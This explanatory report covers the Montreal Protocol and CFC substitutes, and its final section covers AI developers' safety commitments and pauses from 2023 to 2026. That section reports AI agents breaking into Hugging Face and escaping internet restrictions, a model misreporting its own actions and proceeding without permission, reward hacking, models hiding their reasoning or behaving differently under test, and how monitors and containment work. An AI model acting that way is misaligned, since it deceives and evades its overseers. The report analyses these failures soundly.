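HFO-1234yf breaks down almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain carries into soil and water. HFC-134a also forms TFA, but only from about 7–20% of its molecules, so a gram of HFO-1234yf produces several times as much. TFA hardly breaks down in water, and ordinary water treatment does not remove it.

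TFA was also anticipated. Chemical companies funded research on it in the 1990s, and scientists concluded that the expected concentrations were too low to do harm. In 2022, the treaty's environmental effects panel still judged the risk through 2100 to be minimal.

European regulators have become more concerned about TFA. In 2025 the European Chemicals Agency held a consultation on a German proposal to classify it as toxic to reproduction, based largely on malformations in the offspring of exposed rabbits. The proposal concerns whether TFA can cause such harm, not whether it does so at the much lower doses people normally receive from water. The agency was also assessing a proposal by five countries to restrict PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorine compounds often called "forever chemicals".

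That proposal could affect many refrigerants. Delegates at the treaty's November 2025 meeting heard that nearly a third of the gases the treaty controls can count as PFAS (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Whether a gas counts depends on the definition, and some regulators use a narrower one that leaves out TFA and many refrigerants.

Campaigners raised the issue again in November 2026. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* describes a joint statement in which groups from seven countries named PFAS from refrigerants as a threat to the treaty's legacy. The Kenyan group that delivered it pointed to PFAS in the Nairobi River. PFAS also come from firefighting foam, textiles and many other products, so their presence in the river does not show that they came from refrigerants.

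The main argument for caution about TFA is that it persists in the environment. If later research finds harm at lower concentrations, governments will be unable to remove what has already accumulated. Hydrocarbons, ammonia and carbon dioxide contain no fluorine, so they cannot form TFA, but hydrocarbons are flammable, ammonia is toxic and carbon dioxide systems run at high pressure.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

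The phase-out also created a black market. American drivers still owned millions of cars that needed CFC-12, and smugglers could avoid the CFC tax, which by 1995 was about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder.

Smugglers could easily obtain CFCs abroad. Developing countries could legally keep making them until 2010, and Russia continued after its 1996 deadline until other governments paid to close its factories in 2000. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to import. Others declared that their shipments were only passing through to countries where CFCs were still legal. Press reports from Miami ranked CFCs second only to cocaine in value among smuggled goods, though nobody could measure the trade accurately.

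In 1997 the parties agreed that every country should license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. Customs officers could then compare a shipment with a permit, and governments could compare an exporter's records with an importer's. Licensing made it riskier to mislabel shipments, but it could not reveal a factory that secretly made CFCs and sold them within the same country.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

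In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although governments were reporting almost no production. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the increase, and the measurements suggested new production in eastern Asia.

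The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then questioned foam makers in China. Several said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, which the HCFC phase-out was making scarce. In 2019 scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

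China inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. Enforcement can work once the source is known, but the illegal emissions had continued for about six years before scientists reported them. Scientists could locate the source of only around half of the increase, because much of the world is too far from any monitoring station. The parties have since looked for places to build more stations.

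HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. In the 2000s, some factories earned carbon credits for destroying it. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, which gave owners a reason to make more HCFC-22. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

According to NRDC, reported HFC-23 emissions fell sharply around 2014, but atmospheric measurements did not show the same drop. Recent studies suggest that eastern and northern China could account for 20–50% of the gap. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 as far as practicable, and EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* says the gap raises concerns about compliance. Emissions have fallen recently, and poor reporting could explain part of the difference, so the gap alone does not prove that factories are deliberately breaking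 the rules.

The parties have also become more willing to penalise a country. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had suspended any country's trading rights.

Some emissions are legal because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products, on the assumption that the process consumes nearly all of them. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in *Nature Communications* that found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escaped into the air. If this continues, these emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the mid-latitudes by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Some of these feedstocks are used to make HFCs and HFOs, so part of the leakage comes from producing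 the substitutes. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks.

### The ozone layer and the treaty at the end of 2026

The 2022 scientific assessment is still the latest complete one. It projects that if countries keep to current policies, ozone will recover around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 over the rest of the world, as WMO reports. Scientists have published the executive summary of the next assessment, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end of 2026.

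The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to recovery. In 2025 the hole averaged about 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). A year later it averaged 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest in 48 years of records, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing*.

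The chemicals in the air had hardly changed between the two seasons, but in 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, prolonged the ozone loss. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes NASA scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000. NASA and NOAA now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, slightly later than projected in the 2022 assessment.

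The parties' main decision at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali was to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported during the talks.

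The United States and Australia had argued in July that the last budget far exceeded what countries needed, and the large unspent sum gives that argument some support. But money can also go unspent because projects start late. Developing countries must end nearly all HCFC use by 1 January 2030, and those in Group 1 must make their first HFC cut in 2029, which means much of the work falls within the three years this budget covers. If the panel's lowest estimate is right, they will be at least $535 million short.

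## Did the treaty bring the substitutes about, and did they cost what was forecast?

CFC substitutes spread quickly after September 1987, but the timing alone does not prove that the treaty was the cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited the treaty, later writing that it was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Dugoua, who quotes the line, points out that he supported it only with articles from the *New York Times* and a chemical trade magazine.

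The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had "already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" and that the treaty therefore largely served their interests. A 2002 *New York Times* article had similarly credited the treaty's success in large part to substitutes that were "readily available".

Sunstein's account fits some uses much better than others. Pump sprays and HCFC-22 were on sale in 1987, but HFC-134a for cars was not. DuPont had restarted its research by then, so a transition had arguably begun, but it was at a very early stage. The useful question is whether the treaty made companies work more on the unfinished substitutes than they otherwise would have.

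### Counting patents

Dugoua's study is the first to measure this. She chose 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from a December 1988 report by AFEAS, the industry's research programme, and two from later histories. She searched the text of 2.6 million American patents for every name these molecules go by, including 39 alternative names for HCFC-22. She found 3,270 patents that mentioned at least one of the molecules. A similar search of scientific journals found 1,926 articles.

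Chemical research might have grown in these years anyway, so Dugoua compared patents on the substitutes with patents on hazardous air pollutants, a group of toxic chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that American law singled out for control in 1990. These chemicals also have many industrial uses, but they have nothing to do with ozone. If patents on the substitutes rose much faster, a general boom in research could not explain the difference.

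Dugoua made the comparison in two ways. The first, difference-in-differences, takes the change in patents for the average substitute and subtracts the change for the average comparison chemical. For the comparison, she used the 28 pollutants whose patent counts had followed the trend most similar to the substitutes' before the treaty. The average substitute had appeared in 5.4 patents a year before the treaty. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than the comparison would predict, an increase of about 400%.

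That method counts some patents several times, because nearly 40% of them mention more than one substitute. Dugoua's other method, synthetic control, treats all 14 molecules as one and counts each patent once. It combines patent counts for other pollutants in proportions that closely match the substitutes' record up to 1985, then uses the combination to estimate how many patents there would have been later without the treaty. Between 1988 and 1992, the actual number exceeded the estimate by an average of 84 patents a year, or about 135%.

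| Method | Increase in patents | Increase in articles | First statistically significant year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | About 400% | About 500% | 1989 for patents, 1990 for articles |
| Synthetic control | About 135% | About 180% | 1989 for patents, 1992 for articles |

The lower estimate is the safer one because it avoids the double counting. It still means that patents on the substitutes more than doubled.

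The details of the patents match what companies were doing at the time. HFC-134a appeared in about one patent a year before 1987 and about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990. Lubricant patents, once rare among those mentioning substitutes, became common as engineers looked for oils that would mix with the new refrigerants. After the treaty, 566 companies took out patents that mentioned a substitute, and 87% of them had never done so before. But the other 13% accounted for 57% of the patents.

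Dugoua's list of molecules could make the search for substitutes before the treaty look smaller than it was. AFEAS drew up most of the list fifteen months after the signing, when companies had already settled on their favourites, so it would leave out any candidates that chemists had tried and dropped in the 1970s.

All 14 molecules are also fluorocarbons, so the study does not count patents on hydrocarbon propellants, water-based cleaning, no-clean soldering or recycling, which replaced much more CFC use than HFCs did. It measures how the treaty period affected research on new chemicals, which were only part of how industry gave up CFCs.

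### Hidden inventions and consumer pressure

Companies might have developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty created a market. European producers suspected DuPont of something like this in 1986. Dugoua reasons that if companies had done so, the signing would have set off a rush to patent, because several firms were working on the same molecules and any firm that waited could lose its claim to a rival.

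Monthly figures show that patent applications grew gradually over the two years after the signing, without such a rush. Firms that had never patented a substitute followed much the same path as firms that had. DuPont and its American rival Allied are a partial exception. Within weeks of the signing, both applied for patents that later inventors cited often, so they probably had some work ready. But most of their patents date from after 1989.

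This makes it unlikely that anyone was hiding a finished product. Some companies may still have had a head start, because a patent count doesn't include knowledge they never patented, such as which candidates had already failed. DuPont and ICI could both return to research from the 1970s.

Dugoua also tested whether consumers drove the research. The ozone hole was famous by 1988, and companies may have wanted products they could advertise as safe. She used 1,001 requests to the EPA for permission to use a particular substitute for a particular purpose to identify six molecules, out of the 14, whose uses shoppers would never see, such as large building chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all six also rose sharply.

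Shoppers' choices therefore probably explain little of the increase. Public concern could still have mattered in other ways, because voters pressed governments and campaigners pressed companies. AT&T hurried to replace the solvent CFC-113 after an environmental group named the company as a large emitter, although its customers never saw the chemical.

### What else could have caused the increase

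The treaty was one of several events that gave companies a reason to look for substitutes. Others were the ozone findings and DuPont's promise of March 1988, the American tax and a new American clean air law in 1990, and the agreements in London and Copenhagen.

Dugoua says her estimate includes the effects of the treaty's ratification, its later amendments and the national laws that carried it out. It must also include any effect of the 1988 science. The comparison chemicals can only filter out events that also affected them, and none of these events affected benzene.

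The timing of the patents does not separate these causes either. The increase became statistically significant in 1989, but research that started in 1986, 1987 or 1988 could have led to patents that year. DuPont and ICI had resumed work in 1986 because they expected some kind of regulation, before anyone knew what the treaty would require.

The estimate also depends on what would have happened without a treaty. Dugoua assumes that governments would have taken only limited action on their own, and notes that none had made costly cuts before 1987. But Congress was already considering deep American cuts in 1987. If the talks in Montreal had failed, the United States might have passed a strict law. That law would have forced DuPont and Allied to do much of the same research, though foreign producers would have had less reason to join them.

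The treaty's own effect is therefore probably smaller than the increase Dugoua measured, though nobody can say by how much. The evidence better supports the broader claim that companies did far more research once they expected binding limits on CFCs. That claim also fits what happened in 1981, when manufacturers ended their research as the prospect of regulation faded.

### How companies' choices shaped the rules

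Companies decided which substitutes to develop and when to sell them, an influence Falkner calls "technological power". He objects to accounts in which governments set the rules and companies simply adapt. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes, so they had to judge what was feasible largely from what companies were doing.

He points out that the treaty did not distinguish between uses of CFCs, so its rules cannot explain why aerosol and electronics makers gave up CFCs much faster than refrigeration companies did. The cost of changing and how closely each industry depended on chemical suppliers explain the difference much better.

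Companies' investments also influenced what governments asked for. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to some HCFCs, while the United States and France, home to the leading HCFC producers, wanted to keep them longer. Falkner calls this a near reversal of the mid-1980s, when the Americans pushed for a strict treaty and the Europeans resisted.

He does not claim that companies controlled the negotiations. The CFC producers had fought regulation for more than ten years and lost, and competition then kept them from agreeing on a common position. They had the most influence over the choice of substitutes and the speed of the later cuts.

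Falkner's argument is compatible with Dugoua's results, since the prospect of limits can explain why research grew, and companies' decisions can explain why it produced HFC-134a for cars and hydrocarbons for spray cans. But his argument makes her estimate harder to interpret. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992 partly because research had gone well, so the later agreements were a result of innovation as well as a cause of it.

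### Barrett's model and Dugoua's reply

Under a model the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994, treaties like this one should change very little. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, but every country shares the benefits. No world government can force countries to take part, so an agreement lasts only if no member would do better by leaving.

Barrett concluded that broad treaties form mainly when countries gain little by cooperating, and the Montreal Protocol became the standard example. If cuts are expensive, a country that leaves the treaty saves a lot of money and still benefits from the cuts others make, so large agreements collapse. If cuts are cheap, countries have little reason to leave, but most of them would have made the cuts anyway.

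The EPA's figures seem to support him. In its final analysis, published in August 1988, the agency estimated that an option closely resembling the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion up to 2075. The benefits to Americans would be $3,575 billion if most other countries took part and $1,373 billion if none did. Given those estimates, the United States should have been willing to act alone. But it had made no major cut since the 1978 aerosol ban, and a treaty that brought in other countries would add about $2.2 trillion to its benefits, unless those countries would have made the same cuts anyway.

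Dugoua replies that Barrett's model leaves out innovation. If early cuts lead companies to find cheaper methods, a treaty that achieves little at first can make a more ambitious one possible later. She therefore sees the agreements in London and Copenhagen, more than the original treaty, as the real success.

Suppose four identical countries can each eliminate their pollution in two steps, each removing half. The second step costs a country 10 and produces benefits worth 4, of which each of the four countries receives 1. If all four took the second step, each would pay 10 and receive 4, so they would be worse off even under a perfectly enforced treaty.

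Now suppose the four countries agree to make only the first half of the cuts, and what their companies learn lowers the cost of the second half to 3. If all four then make the second cut, each pays 3 and receives 4, so an agreement that made no sense at the start would now leave every country better off by 1.

The four countries would still need a treaty. A country that made the second cut alone would pay 3 and receive only 1. If the other three made the cut, a country would do better by staying out, since it would receive 3 and pay nothing. The agreement would hold only if staying out carried a penalty of more than 2. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were meant as such a penalty. Innovation also reduces the penalty needed, which would have been more than 9 at the original cost.

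Whether a treaty adds much depends on who receives the benefit of a cut. Ozone loss affects everyone, so it is more accurate to treat the benefit as shared. If the whole benefit of 4 went to the country that made the cut, each country would act alone as soon as the cost fell to 3, and Barrett would be right that a treaty adds little. A very large country like the United States is nearer to that case than a small one, because it receives a bigger share of the benefit from its own cuts.

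In the simplest version of Dugoua's argument, costs fall because countries have already made some cuts, even if only the cheap ones. Her evidence makes that doubtful, because patents on substitutes did not rise after the cheap aerosol bans of the 1970s. Patents did rise after 1987, but they were already rising before the treaty's first limit, a freeze on CFC use, took effect in July 1989.

Companies seem to have been preparing for the stricter limits they expected next. Dugoua also argues that the signing changed what firms believed about the future, and this explanation fits the dates better. A modest first treaty probably leads to research only if companies expect stricter limits to follow. The Montreal Protocol already included a 50% cut for 1998 and regular reviews at which governments could tighten it.

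### What the EPA and Hammitt found

The EPA published a draft of its cost analysis in December 1987, three months after the signing, and reached the same main conclusion in the final version. It estimated a cost of $21 billion, assuming that companies would adopt alternatives quickly. For the strictest option it studied, which included an 80% cut by the United States, the estimated cost ranged from $24 billion to $65 billion, depending on how fast industry responded.

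The benefits looked so large because the EPA assumed that, without controls, CFC use would grow until 2050 and at least half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. That would cause about 3.7 million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075, and the agency valued each life at $3 million. Governments would surely have acted before ozone loss got that bad, so the benefits estimate is probably too high.

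Even so, only a very large error in the cost estimate would have changed the conclusion. The EPA had discounted future benefits by 2% a year. When it raised the rate to 6%, which makes distant benefits count for much less, the value of the cancer deaths avoided was still about 12 times the cost.

The EPA also considered what would happen if the new chemicals arrived late. It expected a one-year delay to matter little if industries were moderately quick to save and recycle CFCs. If they were slow and the delay lasted two years, the country would struggle to meet the 20% cut due in 1993, and CFC buyers would pay over $10 billion more because of higher prices. The first HFC-134a plants opened in 1990, two years earlier than the EPA had expected, although output stayed small until 1993.

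Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, checked American cost forecasts against the market price of each CFC. When supply is limited, the price shows roughly what it would cost the remaining buyers to cut their use slightly further.

| CFC | Forecast of May 1986 | Forecast of August 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Much too high | Apparently too low |
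| CFC-113 | Slightly too low | Apparently too low |

The first forecast, made more than a year before the treaty, was too pessimistic about the two most widely used CFCs. The later forecast, published in the same month as the EPA's final analysis, was too optimistic, perhaps because companies had announced several alternatives by then. Governments also brought the end date forward after 1988, and buyers who expected a shortage may have bid up prices.

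The result for CFC-113 is surprising because electronics firms gave it up so quickly. But a market price mostly reflects the buyers who find it hardest to switch, so it can stay high even when most users have switched cheaply. Hammitt's comparison is therefore better evidence of the cost of the last cuts than of the total cost.

### The price of staying cool

Later forecasts covered a complete phaseout of CFCs rather than a 50% cut. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost at about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide. It assumed that HCFCs would cost twice as much as CFCs, and HFCs three times as much. A new car air conditioner would cost $50 more, a new household refrigerator $60 more, and each large chiller $25,000 more.

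Two years later the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns for less regulation, published a much higher figure. Lieberman (1994), in *The High Cost of Cool*, estimated that the phase-out would cost Americans $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion from 1994 to 2003 for refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or roughly $445 to $994 per household.

| Lieberman's estimate for 1994–2003 | Billions of dollars |
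|---|---|
| Car and truck air conditioners | 28.0–42.0 |
| Extra energy use | 0–32.1 |
| Household refrigerators | 4.0–8.0 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 3.0–5.4 |
| Large chillers | 4.4–5.0 |
| HCFCs and equipment that uses them | 5.1–6.9 |

Lieberman calculated the largest item by assuming that 140 million vehicles would each need two more services before they were scrapped, and that each service would cost $100 to $150 more than before. That makes 280 million visits in ten years, or 28 million a year, although he reports that garages were then servicing about 20 million air conditioners a year. Some of the extra visits could come from drivers who used to refill their own air conditioners with small cans of CFC-12, which shops could no longer sell to the public.

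Part of this money was a transfer, in the sense the EPA used. CFC-12 cost less than $1 a pound wholesale before the limits and $8 to $10 in 1994. About half of the 1994 price was tax, which went from drivers to the government, and some of the rest was extra profit for whoever still had CFCs to sell. But the tax on a full three-pound refill was about $13, so most of the increase Lieberman predicted would have to come from scarcer CFCs, extra labour and the equipment that mechanics now had to use to capture old refrigerant.

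The energy estimate is the least certain. Lieberman noted that studies by the EPA, the Energy Department and industry had found little or no increase in energy use. He objected that they compared new CFC-free machines with old CFC machines rather than equally modern ones. His objection is reasonable, but nobody was building modern CFC machines to compare. His upper energy figure came from the middle of another study's hypothetical range and makes up almost a third of his highest total.

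Lieberman was right that the main substitute, HFC-134a, was expensive at first. It cost at least $7 a pound in 1994, or about $15 a kilogram, more than double the $6.75 a kilogram the National Academies had assumed two years earlier. DuPont had told reporters in 1987 to expect two to five times the price of CFCs, but the 1994 price was more than seven times what CFC-12 had cost before the limits.

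Aerosol makers and electronics firms never had to buy HFC-134a, so its high price did not make the whole phase-out equally expensive. The early forecasts were too low for those who did have to buy it, mainly the owners and makers of cars and refrigerators. Yet ICI's managers recalled that competition had pushed prices below what they expected, so sellers had apparently been counting on even higher prices.

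### Whether regulators usually overestimate costs

Supporters of regulation often say that it costs less than forecast because companies find better methods. They often cite the American programme to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations. Industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts with results for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. One reason for the high forecasts was unexpected inventions. Another was that some rules reduced pollution by less than planned, which lowered both the cost and the benefit.

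Harrington and colleagues also suggest that companies protest when an official estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high. They found that the two American agencies with the most rules in the sample, the EPA and the workplace safety regulator, had underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they had overestimated it. Forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. The American controls on CFCs combined quotas with a tax, so the 1986 forecast fits that pattern for CFC-11 and CFC-12, but the 1988 forecast does not.

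Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) are more cautious in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. They describe the older evidence that costs were overestimated as "largely suggestive", because the reviews covered few rules, often the same ones, and measured actual costs only roughly. They examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that only a few provided any evidence on a rule's total cost.

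Fraas and colleagues found that for nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way from what the EPA had expected. Many electronics makers likewise adopted no-clean soldering, which was not among the main alternatives the EPA listed in 1988. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan how to measure a rule's real costs when they adopt it, since researchers who start years later often cannot get the data.

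## 2023 to 2026: AI commitments that depend on unfinished safety methods

Most promises to hold back dangerous AI systems have come from the companies that build them. A company typically says it will stop if it cannot make a system safe enough. To keep that promise, it needs safety methods, which are techniques for making an AI system behave as intended or for showing that it does. These methods were still immature at the end of 2026, so it matters what each promise requires when a method is missing.

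At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers made an early, much less demanding promise to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

### The Seoul commitments

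On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier systems are general-purpose ones at least as capable as the most advanced in existence. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also signed. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

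Each company that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It would check how close its models were to those thresholds and continue developing or deploying them only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk low enough.

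On paper, a company without an adequate safety method has to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. The commitments are voluntary and specify no penalty.

Governments meant to fill part of this gap. The UK government announced that 27 countries at the same summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons. In 2026 OpenAI was still calling for international standards that would define good evidence and set a minimum level of safeguards, which suggests that governments had not settled the matter.

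### How company pledges changed

Some companies had already written similar conditions into their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports that three early policies all set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

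The change can be defended on the grounds that a company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful one. An objection is that the promise now lapses when competition is closest and a company has the most reason to cut corners. The Seoul text has no exception for companies without a lead, although Anthropic could point to the clause that lets approaches evolve.

Meanwhile, laws had begun to address some of the same issues. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept its own Preparedness Framework, which goes further than the law in places, as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

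OpenAI also made a new conditional promise about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely," the company wrote, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The decision would depend on whether people could keep control and on "informed democratic choices". Like DuPont's 1975 pledge, the quoted passage does not specify a test or who would apply it.

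### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

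Both models caused trouble without being released to the public, so a promise that covered only public release would not have applied to either. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of building and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence that its safeguards worked. Early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path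 to Astra* (2026).

In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. About a week later it scrapped the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

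These decisions show that a company will sometimes stop when its safety methods fall short, even when it loses something by stopping. They are weaker evidence about what it would do under more pressure. OpenAI chose when each pause began and what would end it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described the GPT-6.1 decision as normal, because users would not have liked the model. A model that misreports its own actions is both dangerous and a poor product, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that would sell well.

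According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade report, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI complained that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

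### What governments added

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts could not enforce it.

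Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such talks don't limit what either country may build.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027. If it sets common tests, checking whether a company has kept its promises could become easier, but companies would still be writing their own rules.

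### What the safety methods can show

Much of the public evidence from 2026 on safety methods comes from OpenAI, which had a series of failures to explain. Its admissions of weakness deserve more trust than its claims of progress, because it gains less from admitting weakness.

Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. During reinforcement learning, a model can earn a high score by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem, and training then reinforces the cheating. Developers can repair faulty tasks and penalise cheating, which can improve behaviour on the tasks they check but doesn't establish how the model will act elsewhere. Newer models are not necessarily better behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests.

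In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) conceded that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company instead relies heavily on containment during training, running models on isolated computers with no live internet connection. It tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out, but says it learned from the Hugging Face break-in not to depend on containment alone.

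Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. They are much better at finding problems, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, than at proving that none exist, because nobody can test every situation, as OpenAI's long-task model showed in July. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI now says developers should track this and block a model that does it too often.

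A result can also depend on how hard the testers try. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break one system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test requests. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Reasoning monitoring relies on the steps that many models write out before acting. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, a monitor, usually another AI system, can catch it. A model that leaves the plan out is harder to catch. Training could teach a model to hide its intentions if the automated graders used in training see its written reasoning, so OpenAI recommends that the graders never see it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

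The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August also examines a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. It adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An agent could keep working for up to an hour after the system spots a concern. Monitoring can show that a model misbehaved, but a lack of alerts is weak evidence of good behavior if the model has learned to hide its reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models become more capable.

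A safety case brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about how to write them for frontier AI is still new.

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The proposal doesn't cover the use of finished models.

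The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the process would work:

- Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
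- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run affected.

The guidelines are clearer than the Seoul commitments about what happens when the evidence is missing, because a named person can stop the work. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines do not specify how strong the evidence has to be, so a document that falls well short of a safety case could still get a run approved.

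OpenAI has started to let outsiders check. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

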